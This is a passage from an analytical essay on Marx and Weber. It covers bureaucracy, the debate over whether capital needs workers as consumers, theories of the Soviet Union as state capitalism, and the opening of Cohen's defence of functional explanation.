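Marx expected that once the producers owned the workshops in common, nobody would have to expand capital in order to keep it. He accepted that large-scale work needs direction, as an orchestra needs a conductor, but he did not accept that the direction has to serve profit. Weber expected nationalisation to make things worse. Someone would still have to run the mines and railways, and it would be officials, with no private employers left to balance them. He pointed to the state-owned coal mines of the Saar, where miners lived just as they would have in a private pit, except that they could not strike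 against the state. He said the "dictatorship of the official" was advancing, not that of the worker.

The Saar mines are weaker evidence than Weber supposed. They sold coal in a capitalist market, and he noted that the miners did badly when a pit made little profit. A Marxist would expect this of a state that acts as a capitalist. A better test would be a country that had abolished all private capital. Russia had barely begun to do so in 1918, though Weber had heard that the Bolsheviks were already bringing back piece rates.

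Armies make a clearer comparison because they sell nothing. Marx's theory of accumulation does not directly explain why soldiers obey, so a Marxist would have to explain their obedience by the class whose interests the army serves. Weber thought soldiers obeyed for much the same reason as factory workers. He wrote in 1917 that most Russian soldiers no longer wanted to fight, but that the men who controlled their food and equipment could still force them into the trenches.

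The example was unlucky, because by the time of the 1918 lecture many of those soldiers had left the front and were helping peasants to seize land. An apparatus of this kind can therefore break down. Weber could reply that the new rulers soon needed an army again and had to pay officers of the old regime to run it. But the pressure to organise an army like a machine may come from war, much as the pressure on a mill comes from other mills. In that case, rivalry explains some of what Weber attributed to organisation.

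Weber's best example from public office was the United States, where each new president could replace more than 300,000 officials with party supporters. Weber asked American workers why they put up with such notoriously corrupt amateurs. They answered that they would rather have officials they could despise than officials like Germany's, who would despise them. Despite this strong popular feeling, about 100,000 of these posts required an examination by 1918. Weber's theory predicts this change in any large state, whoever owns its industry.

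But capitalism may have helped trained officialdom grow. Weber argued that a modern firm, with its expensive equipment and exact costings, needs courts and offices whose decisions it can predict. The ideal judge for this purpose is a kind of machine that takes in documents and fees and gives out a verdict. The growth of trained officialdom in a capitalist country therefore doesn't show that it would grow as fast without capitalism. Of the three cases, armies support Weber most, but even there it is unclear how much of the pressure comes from organisation and how much from rivals.

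### Later attempts to join the two

Georg Lukács, a Hungarian Marxist, combined Weber's and Marx's theories in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). His subject was reification, the process by which relations between people come to look like things with laws of their own. As Löwy points out, Lukács drew on Weber as much as on Marx. He kept Weber's description of the spread of calculation, quoting the passage on the machine-like judge, but followed Marx in tracing its cause to production for sale. This explanation works well for commercial law but less well for armies.

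In 1932 the philosopher Karl Löwith compared Weber and Marx. He thought both were asking what happens to human beings once "the 'economy' has become human destiny" (quoted in Undurraga 2016, *A 'class-conscious bourgeois'*). Both had noticed that making money, once a means of living, had become the purpose of life. In Löwith's view, they agreed on the problem but judged it differently.

According to Undurraga, Marx and Weber differed over what people lose. Marx thought of human beings as makers who live in communities and who, under capitalism, lose control of the things they make. Weber cared most about a person's freedom to choose a value and live by it. The Puritan had that freedom, even if his choice was grim, while the modern employee works just as hard without having chosen a value. The theories are therefore easier to combine as accounts of harm than as accounts of causes, since one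 person can suffer both losses, but a decision such as whether to nationalise the mines depends heavily on which cause is the real one.

Löwy's own comparison is less favorable to Weber. He credits both Marx and Weber with seeing that impersonal forces rule modern life, and that a system can be efficient in each part and irrational as a whole. But he objects that Weber ignores exploitation and takes no interest in crises. He calls Weber a "fatalistic and resigned observer", whereas Marx expected workers to overthrow the system.

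### Is fatalism an explanation?

If Löwy is right, the iron cage may offer little to test, because a gloomy mood can fit the facts without explaining them. Weber names no cause when he writes "fate decreed", and in the 1909 speech he simply declared that the advance of bureaucracy was impossible to change.

Translators have made Weber sound gloomier than he was. Löwy quotes a 1919 line in which Weber foresees a polar night rather than the blossoming of summer. But the sociologist Guenther Roth, as Baehr reports, pointed out that in the German Weber says this lies ahead "for the time being". Weber was speaking of Germany's troubles after the Treaty of Versailles, not of the end of civilization.

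Weber did explain why bureaucracies win. He held that they have the same technical advantage over older kinds of administration that machine tools have over handwork. An army or firm without trained officials will therefore tend to lose to one that has them. Once the officials are in place, everyone relies on them for basic needs, and nobody can dismiss them without interrupting the supply. Weber concluded, in a passage Baehr quotes, that their power is "absolutely unbreakable".

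Anyone who takes over the organisation meets the same difficulty. Weber told his audience in 1918 that a trade unionist may know the working conditions in his factory perfectly but has had no chance to learn how to cost a product or judge demand. A union that seized the factory would have to hire people with those skills. Weber expected something similar if the state joined industrial cartels in peacetime. The state's representatives would sit beside factory owners who knew the trade far better, and industry would end up controlling the state.

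This is a mechanism, because it specifies what would happen to an organisation that refused to have trained officials. It does not justify the word "unbreakable". The need for expert staff doesn't determine what an organisation is for or how much of life it should run, and Weber never measured how large the technical advantage was. In his own politics, he assumed that the trend could be resisted to some extent. He told the conference in 1909 that it was impossible to change, but then asked what could be set against it. In 1918 he opposed state control of industry partly because it would remove the last check on bureaucracy. He argued that while government and big business have separate bureaucracies, political power can still curb economic power. Under state control, the two would become a single body with the same interests, and no one outside it would be strong enough to supervise it.

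## The dispute over whether capital needs workers as consumers, 1857–1913

Weber looked for a check on bureaucratic power in the rivalry between government and business. Firms' need for customers might be another check, since wage earners are a large share of the buyers. Owners who impoverished their workers, or replaced them with machines, would seem to lose customers. Marxists argued for decades over whether capital depends on workers in this way.

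### Other people's workers

Marx raised the problem in the fourth notebook of the *Grundrisse*. Every employer wants to pay his own workers as little as possible, but wants other employers' workers to buy as much as possible from him. A cotton spinner, for example, sees his own workers as a cost and nearby miners as customers. Marx thought this role as consumers distinguished wage workers from slaves, who have no wages and buy nothing.

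Suppose a hundred firms each pay 100 shillings a day in wages, and the workers spend all of it, divided evenly among the firms. A firm that cuts its wages by 10 shillings loses little more than a penny in sales. If all hundred firms make the same cut, each saves 10 shillings but takes in 10 shillings less, so none gains. No firm can prevent this by keeping its own wages up, because 99 per cent of what its workers spend goes to other firms. Low wages can therefore limit the sales of all firms together without giving any single firm a reason to pay more.

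The result depends on what the owners do with the money they save. Kalecki (1971), a Polish economist, argued that a general wage cut leaves total profits unchanged if workers spend everything they earn and owners don't change their own spending. But if each owner in the example spends the extra 10 shillings on machines from the other firms, total sales don't fall, and each firm ends up with 10 shillings more profit in the form of new machinery. The later dispute was largely about whether owners could and would keep replacing their workers' spending in this way.

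Marx did not think workers could buy everything they produced, and he quotes the economist Thomas Malthus, who pointed out that if their wages were enough to do so, there would be no profit and no motive to employ them. In a boom, each firm sees other firms' workers buying its goods, assumes their demand is sufficient and expands too far. If demand from buyers other than workers then shrinks, sales collapse. Marx thought firms could keep one another busy for a while by trading coal, machinery and raw materials, but he expected this to fail once the finished goods reached the limit of what people would consume. The Russian economist Tugan-Baranovsky later denied that any such limit existed, but he could not have read this passage, because Marx's notebooks were still unpublished when he died.

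### Two departments

Marx returned to the problem in the second volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1885, after Marx's death. He divided the economy into two departments. Department I makes means of production, such as machines, coal and raw cotton. Department II makes consumer goods for workers and owners. His reproduction schemes are tables of what each department must buy from the other for production to continue. The simplest describes an economy that produces the same amount every year and uses up all its means of production within the year. Its figures can be read as millions of pounds.

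| | Means of production used up | Wages | Surplus value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department I: means of production | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Department II: consumer goods | 2,000 | 500 | 500 | 3,000 |

Department I keeps 4,000 of its output to replace the machines and materials it has used up, and has 2,000 left to sell. Department II needs 2,000 of machines and materials. Its workers and owners consume 1,000 of the 3,000 in consumer goods it produces, and the workers and owners of department I have exactly enough to buy the other 2,000. In an economy without growth, the wages and surplus value of department I must therefore equal the means of production that department II uses up.

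If this balance fails, unsold goods in one department can lead to unsold goods in the other. Suppose the owners in department I cut wages from 1,000 to 500 and hoard the difference. Department II is left with unsold consumer goods worth 500. Unless it has savings or credit, it can replace only 1,500 of its machines and materials, so department I is left with unsold goods worth 500 too. The owners who cut wages therefore sell less to the owners in department II, who may never have dealt with those workers directly.

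In a growing economy, where owners reinvest part of their surplus, the two departments have to grow in matching proportions. Marx used further numerical examples to show that this was possible, at least in theory.

### Machines to make more machines

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky drew a much bolder conclusion from the schemes, in work on English commercial crises that he began publishing in 1894. Rosa Luxemburg quotes him at length in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) to attack him. He claimed that total demand for goods could grow while total consumption fell, as long as owners divided production among industries in the right proportions. Selling any new product gives the seller money to buy another, which need not be a consumer good. When a machine replaces a worker, the worker stops buying food, but the machine's owner buys coal and oil to run it. On this view, crises come from producing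 too much of some goods and too little of others, and never from low consumption as such.

Marx's figures provide a test of the claim. Suppose that in the second year a quarter of the workers and machines in department II move to department I. Output of consumer goods falls from 3,000 to 2,250, and output of means of production rises from 6,000 to 6,750. Workers still earn 1,500 altogether and spend it on consumer goods. Owners still have a surplus of 1,500. They spend half of it on the remaining consumer goods and half on the 750 of machines and materials that firms don't need as replacements, so everything sells.

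In the third year, firms start with 6,750 of means of production. If the same workforce again adds 3,000 of new value, total output rises from 9,000 to 9,750. Owners could cut the output of consumer goods to 2,000, consume only 500 themselves and spend 1,000 on further expansion. Everything would sell again, although consumption would be a third lower than in the first year. In this example only the owners consume less, because total wages stay the same.

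Tugan-Baranovsky then imagined an economy with almost no workers. The Bolshevik economist Nikolai Bukharin (1925) quotes the passage in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, from a 1923 Russian edition. If machines had replaced every worker but one, Tugan-Baranovsky wrote, "one single worker would keep the entire colossus of machines in motion" (English translation). This worker would use them to produce new machines and consumer goods for the capitalists. The working class would disappear, yet the products would still sell. If the capitalists chose to consume less to accumulate more, mines and foundries could use each year's coal and iron to produce still more coal and iron, until the deposits ran out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might sound like nonsense but insisted it was true.

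Tugan-Baranovsky's colossus could grow in tons of coal and iron, but whether it could grow in value depends on the theory of value. For Marx, machines only pass on the value they already have, and new value comes from labour. A single worker would add almost nothing, so the profit on all those machines would be close to zero. (Elsewhere in the *Grundrisse*, Marx predicted that exchange value itself would break down as labour disappeared from production.) Tugan-Baranovsky avoided the problem of near-zero profit by holding, against Marx, that machines create a surplus just as workers do.

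He also cited evidence from existing economies. Mining and machine-making were growing faster than the consumer industries in every industrial country, and consumer goods made up a falling share of British exports. Karl Kautsky, a leading German Marxist whom Luxemburg quotes, had a simpler explanation. A peasant household once grew its own flax and made its own linen, but by 1900 a single shirt might depend on hundreds of firms that supplied cotton, rails, steam engines and railway trucks. Most of these firms made means of production, but all of them were helping to make shirts. An old industrial country could also specialise in machines while other countries used them to make consumer goods.

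Luxemburg added that the shift towards machines would be even faster under socialism. A machine might take 80 hours of labour to build and save 100 hours of work. If workers receive only half the value they add, an owner would have to pay the equivalent of 80 hours to save wages worth 50, so he would not build the machine, although a society that wanted to save labour would. A growing share of machinery in total output is therefore poor evidence that production has become independent of human needs.

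### The missing buyer

Luxemburg's main objection was that the schemes show what would have to happen for accumulation to continue, but not why anyone would make it happen. She wrote that such accumulation could go on for as long as the ink and paper lasted. Tugan-Baranovsky had asked what the workers would produce in a well-proportioned economy, and answered that they would produce means of production and their own subsistence. They would do this to expand production the following year, when they would produce the same things again. Luxemburg called this running in circles. She conceded that Marx's scheme, taken in isolation, allowed such a reading, so she was disputing Marx's assumptions as well as Tugan-Baranovsky's argument.

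Luxemburg wanted to know who buys the goods that contain the part of the surplus that owners mean to invest. Workers can't, because they have only their wages, and owners by definition don't consume this part. Bellofiore (2006) explains why she ruled out two other sources of demand. Officials, clergy and others outside the two main classes live on income that comes out of wages or profits, so their purchases only replace those of workers or owners. Trade between capitalist countries changes the form of the surplus without providing a final buyer for it. Luxemburg concluded that capitalism needs customers outside it, such as peasants and the peoples of the colonies, and that by absorbing them it destroys the markets its growth depends on.

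Bukharin rejected both positions. Against Luxemburg, he argued that growth enlarges its own market, since expanding firms hire more workers, buy more machines and make more profit for their owners to spend. He accepted that this process sometimes breaks down and causes crises, but thought she was wrong to treat it as permanently impossible. Against Tugan-Baranovsky, he argued that every machine is for making something in particular. More coal and iron mean more looms, which mean more cloth, so sooner or later someone must buy a great mass of consumer goods. If the coal and iron served only to produce more coal and iron, the last worker's labour would be pointless.

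The point about looms describes well how industries are connected in practice, but it does not refute the arithmetic, because the owners could keep sending the new machines to mines and foundries. In the joke about the ceiling, the work is judged by its usefulness to people, whereas an owner judges it by whether the iron sells at a profit. Tugan-Baranovsky had already answered this kind of criticism. Kalecki reports that he distinguished a "harmonious" system, which exists to satisfy people's needs, from an "antagonistic" one, which exists to make profits for capitalists. In an antagonistic system, producing coal and steel to make more coal and steel is as reasonable as baking bread, if it is profitable.

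Bukharin thought Tugan-Baranovsky was an apologist for capitalism. Kalecki called Tugan-Baranovsky's theory deeply anticapitalist, because in it capitalism avoids a shortage of customers only by being absurd. Kalecki's reading seems fairer. Even the owners may gain little from such an economy if they keep cutting their own consumption to build more machines.

### Why anyone would keep investing

Tugan-Baranovsky was right that such an economy is arithmetically possible. In a 1967 essay, Kalecki addressed whether its owners would have a motive to run it. He thought Luxemburg was mistaken about who decides whether to invest. She imagined the capitalist class seeing no final buyer for its surplus and refusing to invest. But capitalists, Kalecki wrote, "do not invest as a class". If they did, they might do exactly what Tugan-Baranovsky prescribed and buy each other's machines. *Short note on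 the supermultiplier* (2020) describes this possibility as a tacit pact. Without a pact, an owner who expands while the others hold back may be left with goods he can't sell.

Tugan-Baranovsky had made the opposite mistake by treating a possible use of the surplus as the actual one. Kalecki's example is an economy whose stock of capital grows by 4 per cent a year while another 3 per cent wears out, so owners must invest 7 per cent of the stock each year. As long as they do, firms sell their output and have no reason to invest less. If owners become willing to invest only 6 per cent, investment drops by a seventh, and so does owners' consumption, which Kalecki assumes stays in proportion to investment. Firms that make machines and luxuries dismiss workers, the dismissed workers buy less, and total wages eventually fall by the same fraction. With goods unsold and equipment idle, owners no longer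 want to invest even 6 per cent. Nothing in the example restores the old growth rate, and the economy may end up fluctuating around zero growth.

Growth of this kind therefore needs further support, which Kalecki found mainly in new technology. Owners who invest today expect an advantage over those who invested yesterday, as did the first maker of 24 articles in Marx's example. An owner who expects to take customers from someone with older machines doesn't need to ask who will buy the output of the whole economy. Competition can therefore motivate investment that no one would choose on behalf of owners as a class. But Kalecki did not think this motive was always strong enough. New methods might produce some growth and still leave much of the equipment idle.

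Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, reads Luxemburg's theory as one of too little investment rather than too little consumption, which brings her closer to Kalecki. On that reading, her question about the final buyer was a clumsy way of asking why owners should expect their investments to be profitable. That is a better question than most of her critics recognized, even though her answer was partly wrong.

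Kalecki also corrected Luxemburg's answer. If capitalist firms sell 100 of cloth to peasants and buy 100 of grain from them, the firms spend as much as they earn, so the trade does not help to sell the surplus. Only an excess of exports over imports does, and the peasants can pay for that excess only by borrowing or by selling what they own. The same reasoning applies to government weapons orders, which Luxemburg mentioned but did not consider very important. If the government pays for the weapons by taxing workers, the workers buy less and total sales do not rise. If it borrows from capitalists or taxes their profits, its orders absorb some of the surplus. By 1967 Kalecki thought that arms orders financed by such borrowing or profit taxes played a leading part in keeping American capitalism going.

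Workers' spending thus gives them little protection. A single employer has no reason to maintain that spending, and purchases by other firms or the state can replace it.

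## The Soviet Union and whether taking power ends the compulsion, 1917–1991

A state can replace both the owners of industry and their customers. The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in October 1917 and then took over the banks and the large factories. By 1936 a senior party official expected private producers to account for only 1.5 per cent of the economy.

The Soviet Union is therefore a test of what compels owners. Marx's manufacturer must match his rivals because their cheaper goods take his customers, but a government that owns every factory has no such rivals at home. If competition between private owners is the only source of the compulsion, that government should be free to decide how fast industry grows and how much people consume. Yet within a few years of starting its first five-year plan in 1928, the Soviet government had cut wages, forced millions of peasant families into collective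 farms and moved large numbers of workers into steel and machinery, while the output of consumer goods stagnated.

Some Marxists concluded that the Soviet Union was still capitalist. They argued that a state that owns all industry can still act as a capitalist toward its workers and its rivals, a thesis known as state capitalism. Others thought that calling the country capitalist hid what was new about it.

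### Officials without shares

Leon Trotsky led the Red Army in the civil war, then lost the struggle for power to Joseph Stalin and went into exile. In *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936), he argued that Soviet officials were not a capitalist class because they owned no stocks or bonds and could not leave their positions to their children. He said they lived well by abusing their power over property that legally belonged to the state. He compared the country to a ship whose passengers own it in common but still travel in first, second and third class.

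Trotsky's theory of the degenerated workers' state placed the Soviet Union halfway between capitalism and socialism. He traced the hardship of Soviet workers mainly to poverty. The revolution had occurred in a backward and isolated country, and to raise output the new state resorted to "pressure upon the muscles and nerves of the worker". Poverty also gave officials something to fight over, since only a few people could live comfortably.

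He predicted that officials would eventually want to own what they managed, because privileges are worth only half as much if parents can't pass them on. "It is not enough to be the director of a trust," he wrote; "it is necessary to be a stockholder."

### Power in place of profit

Friedrich Pollock, a German economist in exile in New York, thought that state control freed rulers from economic laws. His essay *State Capitalism* (1941) sets out a model based mainly on Nazi Germany, where most factories still had private owners but the government increasingly told them what to produce. In the model, the government uses a general plan to set how much goes to consumption and how much to expansion. Prices still exist, but the planners use them as tools. The government can spread one factory's loss over the whole economy, so a mistake need not ruin anyone.

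Pollock concluded that the desire for power had replaced the desire for profit as the main motive of the people in charge. The planners had "a great deal of leeway" once they had provided for minimum consumption, repairs and expansion. The remaining limits were natural, such as a lack of raw materials, or political, such as quarrels among the rulers.

He then named a limit that fits neither group well. A state that let its technology fall behind might become militarily inferior, and other states might destroy it. Only a single state that ruled the whole world could safely stop improving its technology.

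But Pollock also thought that an arms race could be useful to dictators. Better-off people have more leisure and more opportunity to think critically, so a ruling group might prefer long hours and low living standards, and talk of foreign aggression would help to justify both. When a foreign threat recedes, rulers who arm out of fear should relax, while those who arm to control their own people should look for another enemy.

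### A country as a single firm

In 1941, the American Marxist Raya Dunayevskaya argued in *Writings on State-Capitalism* that Trotsky should have asked whether workers controlled the means of production, not whether a person or the state legally owned them. Soviet workers did not control them, so in her view the government had the same relation to the whole economy as a capitalist has to a single enterprise. Her later article *A Contribution on the Discussion on Russia* added that the law of value operates on the world market, so a country could remain capitalist even with only one capitalist in it.

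Her collaborator C.L.R. James, in *C.L.R. James on the Russian Question*, listed four historical conditions of capitalist production: a world market, wage workers who are nominally free, a class that monopolises the means of production, and private producers selling on an uncertain market. The Soviet Union plainly lacked such producers, and its restrictions on changing jobs made it doubtful that its workers were even nominally free. Workers' Liberty's *The fantasy of state capitalism in the USSR* objects that Dunayevskaya showed at most that the country had a ruling class, and assumed that the class was capitalist. The objection is fair, because many societies have separated workers from control of their tools without being under any pressure to keep expanding production. The separation alone therefore can't explain the five-year plans.

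Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist who had moved from Palestine to Britain, first set out his explanation of the pressure in 1948. In *State Capitalism in Russia* he begins by conceding to his opponents that the Soviet economy, taken by itself, worked like one enormous factory and was not governed by Marx's law of value. If people in a capitalist country want more shoes than the factories make, the price of shoes rises, and the higher profit draws money and workers into the trade. In Russia the price might rise too, but factories would make more shoes only if the government ordered them. Russian workers also had only one employer, so they could not really sell their labour to the highest bidder.

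Cliff argued that foreign rivals put the Soviet government in the position of a firm among other firms. Without them, its rulers could have divided up the country's labour however they liked. The rivals rarely competed with it through trade. On the official figures Cliff prints, Soviet foreign trade fell by two-thirds between 1930 and 1937, even as industry multiplied. The competition was mainly military, so the government wanted tanks and aircraft where a firm would want money. To get them, it had to favour heavy industry over consumer goods, and to hold down wages and improve its technology much as a firm does when a competitor undercuts it.

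Cliff gives no numerical example, but a simple one shows why an arms race might force a poor country to invest as well as make weapons. Suppose a rich country produces 400 units a year and spends 5 per cent, or 20 units, on arms. A poor country that produces 100 units must spend 20 per cent of its output to match it. If the poor country can double its output while the rich country's output and arms spending stay the same, those 20 units will take only 10 per cent. Its rulers therefore have a reason to build steelworks before tanks.

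The poor country in this example could have some slack if half as many arms were enough to deter an attack, because it would then need only 10 units from the start.

### Is an arms race a market?

Mandel (1969) attacked this theory in a pamphlet against Cliff's colleague Michael Kidron. He pointed out that General Motors also plans its internal production, and that its gearbox department doesn't sell gearboxes to its car-body department. The company is capitalist because it has to sell the finished cars. If wages or costs rise too far, it loses buyers to other carmakers.

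Mandel then imagined that the workers had taken over General Motors and sold only 1 per cent of their output to outsiders. Hostile capitalists might threaten them with force, so they would have to make weapons and try to keep up with outside technology, whether they ran the company democratically or "a hideous gang of foremen and engineers" had seized control. Mandel therefore accepted that foreign rivals influenced Soviet plans. He denied that this made the country capitalist, since states such as Rome and Carthage had been rivals long before capitalism. He also thought that trade worth about 1 per cent of output was too small to make the Soviet Union capitalist.

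Harman (1969), in *The Inconsistencies of Ernest Mandel*, replied for Cliff's side. He argued that when Rome and Carthage fought, a more productive method in one did not force the other to keep reorganising its workshops and fields. Modern military rivalry does have this effect, because an army's strength depends on the industry behind it. Harman also found a weakness in Mandel's explanation, which held that Soviet officials cared about their own consumption and were under no economic compulsion to maximise output, yet also appealed to an "inner logic" of planning that called for maximum output. Harman answered that plans have no needs of their own because people decide what they are for, and that officials who wanted only villas and cars would not have planned for hundreds of millions of tons of iron and steel.

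Much of this quarrel is about what to call the system, and Mandel has the better case on that. If military pressure is enough to make a state capitalist, it is hard to see how any modern state with powerful enemies could avoid being capitalist, including the democratic workers' company he imagined. But Harman is right that the pressure can affect wages, hours and methods inside the factory, and a person can accept this without calling the Soviet Union capitalist.

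The comparison with a market has another weakness, which neither of them discusses. Marx's manufacturer with the old method loses a shilling a day per worker and can see in his accounts roughly how long he has left. A state that falls behind in armaments may lose nothing for twenty years and then lose everything in a month. Until there is a war, nobody can be sure how many arms are enough. Rulers' beliefs about their enemies therefore matter far more than a yarn manufacturer's beliefs about his competitors, and rulers have more opportunity to exaggerate the threat.

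### Ten years to catch up

The most famous evidence for Cliff's view is a speech Stalin gave to industrial managers on 4 February 1931, published as *The Tasks of Business Executives*. Stalin told those who asked whether the pace of industrialization could be slower that it could not, and listed those who had beaten old Russia because it was backward, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese barons. "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries," he said, adding that they had to catch up in ten years or they would go under.

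Stalin's ten-year deadline was partly luck, though it has made the speech look prophetic, since Germany invaded in June 1941, ten years and four months later. When he gave the speech, Hitler was not yet in power and Japan had not yet invaded Manchuria. But his general fear was reasonable, because foreign armies had intervened in the Russian civil war only about a decade earlier.

Stalin also had a reason to frighten this audience. Industrial output had grown by 25 per cent in 1930, short of the planned 31 or 32, and he now wanted 45 per cent in a single year from the same managers. In the same speech he boasted that production was falling sharply in every capitalist country. A world slump was an odd time to speed up if foreign rivals were setting the Soviet pace, although a country that believed itself fifty years behind might have seen it as a chance to narrow the gap.

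Stalin gave another motive, the Soviet Union's duty to the workers of the world to show that socialism could succeed. He said the party placed this duty above its obligations at home. Anyone who accepts his statements about foreign enemies as sincere should explain why they discount this one.

The statistics support the idea of a forced build-up but do not settle its cause. Official figures show industrial output growing 7.5-fold between 1928 and 1940. In *The Nature of Stalinist Russia*, Cliff thought this much too high, because the reported value of machinery and steel products had risen thirteenfold while the tonnage of coal, iron and steel had risen only three- to fivefold. Prices are easier to falsify than tonnages. He estimated a fivefold increase in output, or about 14 per cent a year, which is still very fast.

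Military spending rose steeply later in the 1930s, and by 1940 defence took roughly a third of the state budget. The burden on the economy is uncertain, since the government set the price of weapons and kept much of its military spending secret. Spending rose while Germany was rearming, as one would expect if the rulers were responding to a threat. But the harshest measures, including the collectivisation of farming, came before 1934, when defence took a much smaller share of the budget. Cliff's supporters can reply that the country had to build steelworks before it could build tanks, but the same order of events would also fit rulers who wanted heavy industry for its own sake.

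### Reasons other than fear

Harman concluded by elimination that pressure from foreign ruling classes must have driven steel production. He reasoned that the officials' desire for consumption could not explain it, and that a plan has no desires. His argument leaves out at least three other possible causes.

Ideology is one explanation for the Soviet drive to industrialize and collectivize farms. The Bolsheviks believed that socialism needed large-scale industry and that small private farms would keep breeding capitalism. In the 1931 speech, Stalin was proud that state and collective farms already supplied half of the grain sold on the market. Many party members would have wanted these changes even without a foreign military threat.

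Another explanation is the rulers' interest in power. Peasants who own their grain can refuse to sell it, so a government that depends on them has to bargain. Collective farms largely ended the bargaining. They also helped to cause a famine in 1932–33 that killed millions, and the country lost a large part of its livestock, so collectivization is hard to see as sensible preparation for war. Foreign rivalry also did not require Stalin to purge the Red Army from 1937, killing three of its five marshals. A mill owner who feared his competitors would be unlikely to dismiss his best managers, so the purge fits Pollock's motive of keeping power at home much better than Cliff's comparison with a competing firm.

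Organisation was another cause, as Weber's 1918 prediction of rule by officials would suggest. Mandel describes how Stalin's government gave factory directors many conflicting orders but let them know that the target for gross output came first. Directors kept their privileges if they met it and might lose their freedom or their lives if they didn't. They learned to ask for more workers and materials than they needed and to understate what their factories could produce. Such a system will push daily for greater quantity even if nobody in it is thinking about foreign armies, but these incentives don't explain who decided to put steel ahead of shoes.

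These causes could easily work together. A leader who wanted to crush the peasants could sincerely believe that foreign enemies made it necessary, and the belief would also be convenient. The best test of how much the foreign threat compelled Soviet rulers is what happened when they chose a slower pace.

### Two decisions to ease the pressure

They did so for most of the 1920s. In 1921, after years of civil war and a wave of peasant revolts, Lenin's government introduced the New Economic Policy. Peasants paid a tax and could sell the rest of their crop, and private traders returned, while the state kept the banks and the large factories. By Harman's own account, until 1928 pressure from different social groups at home determined wages, peasant consumption and the balance between heavy and light industry. He writes that there "was growth, but no 'urge to accumulate'."

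Foreign powers were no friendlier in those years. Britain broke off relations in 1927, which caused a war scare in Moscow, but nobody attacked. The Soviet government therefore had some slack, at least for seven years. Alexei Rykov, its head, was still defending a more moderate course in 1929. In *The Situation in the Soviet Union* (1929), he said that the country had achieved an "unprecedented rate of economic development" despite "extremely bad organisation". He was not a neutral judge of his own record, and part of the growth came from restarting factories that had stood idle since the wars.

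Under this policy, heavy industry grew more slowly than many of the rulers wanted, and peasants withheld grain in the winter of 1927–28 because the state offered too little for it. The government could have paid more, but Stalin sent officials to seize the grain. Over the next two years he defeated Rykov and Bukharin, who had argued against forcing the pace. Both were dead by 1938, after show trials. Harman writes that in 1928 "reality" forced the officials to industrialise, but he admits that a substantial section of them resisted and that the result was not automatic. The men who favoured a slower pace were defeated by a rival inside their own party, not by a foreign power.

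A slower pace might have left the country defenceless in 1941. The rulers survived for some years in the 1920s without racing to catch up, but this does not show that they could have done so indefinitely.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, made the opposite change to Stalin's. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men without waiting for the West to do the same. When the communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall the following year, he did not send in troops, as his predecessors had done in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. No foreign army took advantage of either decision. Nuclear weapons probably gave him slack that Stalin had lacked in 1931, since a country that can destroy any invader does not need as many tanks as its rivals.

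But the rulers lost Eastern Europe, then the party's monopoly of power, and in December 1991 the state itself, far more than they had lost in the 1920s. The arms cuts were only a small part of the reason. Gorbachev had also loosened censorship, allowed contested elections and weakened central planning, and several republics wanted independence. Cliff's followers can argue that Gorbachev had no real choice, because the economy could no longer bear the cost of the arms race. That explains why some retreat was attractive, but not why earlier leaders, who also faced a richer rival, kept arming.

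The aftermath supports Trotsky on one point. Many Soviet directors and officials became owners of the enterprises they had managed, so when the system ended, some of the rulers lost their power and others became rich. Mandel had thought capitalism could return only by breaking the workers' fierce resistance, but they resisted much less than he expected.

### What taking control changed

Pollock was partly right about the leeway, because the Bolsheviks abolished the mechanism that threatened Marx's manufacturer. A Soviet factory could lose money for years without closing, and no lender or cheaper competitor could force the government to change its wages or hours. The government could also reverse its economic policy in a way no single capitalist could, as it did in 1921 and 1928.

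The Soviet Union still faced other states whose armies it did not control, and this limited how weak it could safely become. For much of the period the limit was loose, and the rulers chose much of what they did in the name of military necessity. The limit tightened when Germany rearmed. The model of the Soviet Union as one firm among others is therefore most useful for the late 1930s and the war, and least useful for explaining why Stalin turned on the peasants in 1928.

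Taking control changed much less for workers. They still depended on a wage, and Trotsky wrote that they had lost all influence over the management of the factory. Postone later argued that state ownership and planning had left the capitalist form of labour in place. In one respect Soviet workers were worse off than those in Marx's Lancashire. A mill hand there could at least leave one master for another, but a Soviet worker who changed factories still worked for the state.

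## Functional explanation and Elster's demand for mechanisms, 1978–1986

Harman objected to Mandel that a plan has no needs of its own, and the same objection applies to capital. Marxists often wrote that capital requires a reserve of unemployed workers, because employers could not hold wages down if everybody had a job. Even if employers do benefit from unemployment, it doesn't follow that there will be any, any more than a farmer's need for rain makes it rain. Employers have to dismiss people or decline to hire them, and the Marxists' claim doesn't explain why they would.

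In *Capital*, Marx did explain how a reserve of unemployed people arises. When firms have hired nearly everyone, wages rise and profits fall. Firms then expand more slowly or bring in machines, and some workers lose their jobs. Employers take these steps for their own reasons, and none of them has to want a reserve of unemployed people. Once the steps are known, saying that capital "requires" unemployment adds nothing. But for many similar claims, such as that the state does whatever capital needs, no one had worked out the steps.

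G. A. Cohen, a philosopher at University College London, and Jon Elster, a Norwegian political scientist, both admired Marx but disagreed about whether such claims could still explain anything. They belonged to analytical Marxism, a movement that restated Marx's ideas using modern logic and economics.

### Cohen's consequence laws

A functional explanation explains why something exists or persists by citing its beneficial effects on something else. Cohen defended such explanations in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He gives two examples in an essay in John Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986). Birds have hollow bones because they make flying easier, and shoe factories are large because large factories produce more cheaply.

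These explanations seem to run backwards in time, since a factory has to be large before its size can save money. Cohen answered that the factory is large because it was already true that a large factory *would* save money, not because of the later saving.

Cohen thought Marx needed explanations of this form to avoid contradicting himself. Marx held that the economy explains the law, yet a factory owner has power over his factory because the law gives him rights to it. Both can be true if a society has its property laws because those laws would support a certain kind of economy.

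To back up such an explanation, Cohen relied on what he called a consequence law, which has the form

(A → B) → A

In words, whenever A would bring about B, A occurs. The inner arrow has to mean "would bring about", because if it had the weaker meaning it has in elementary logic, the whole formula would be equivalent to A alone.

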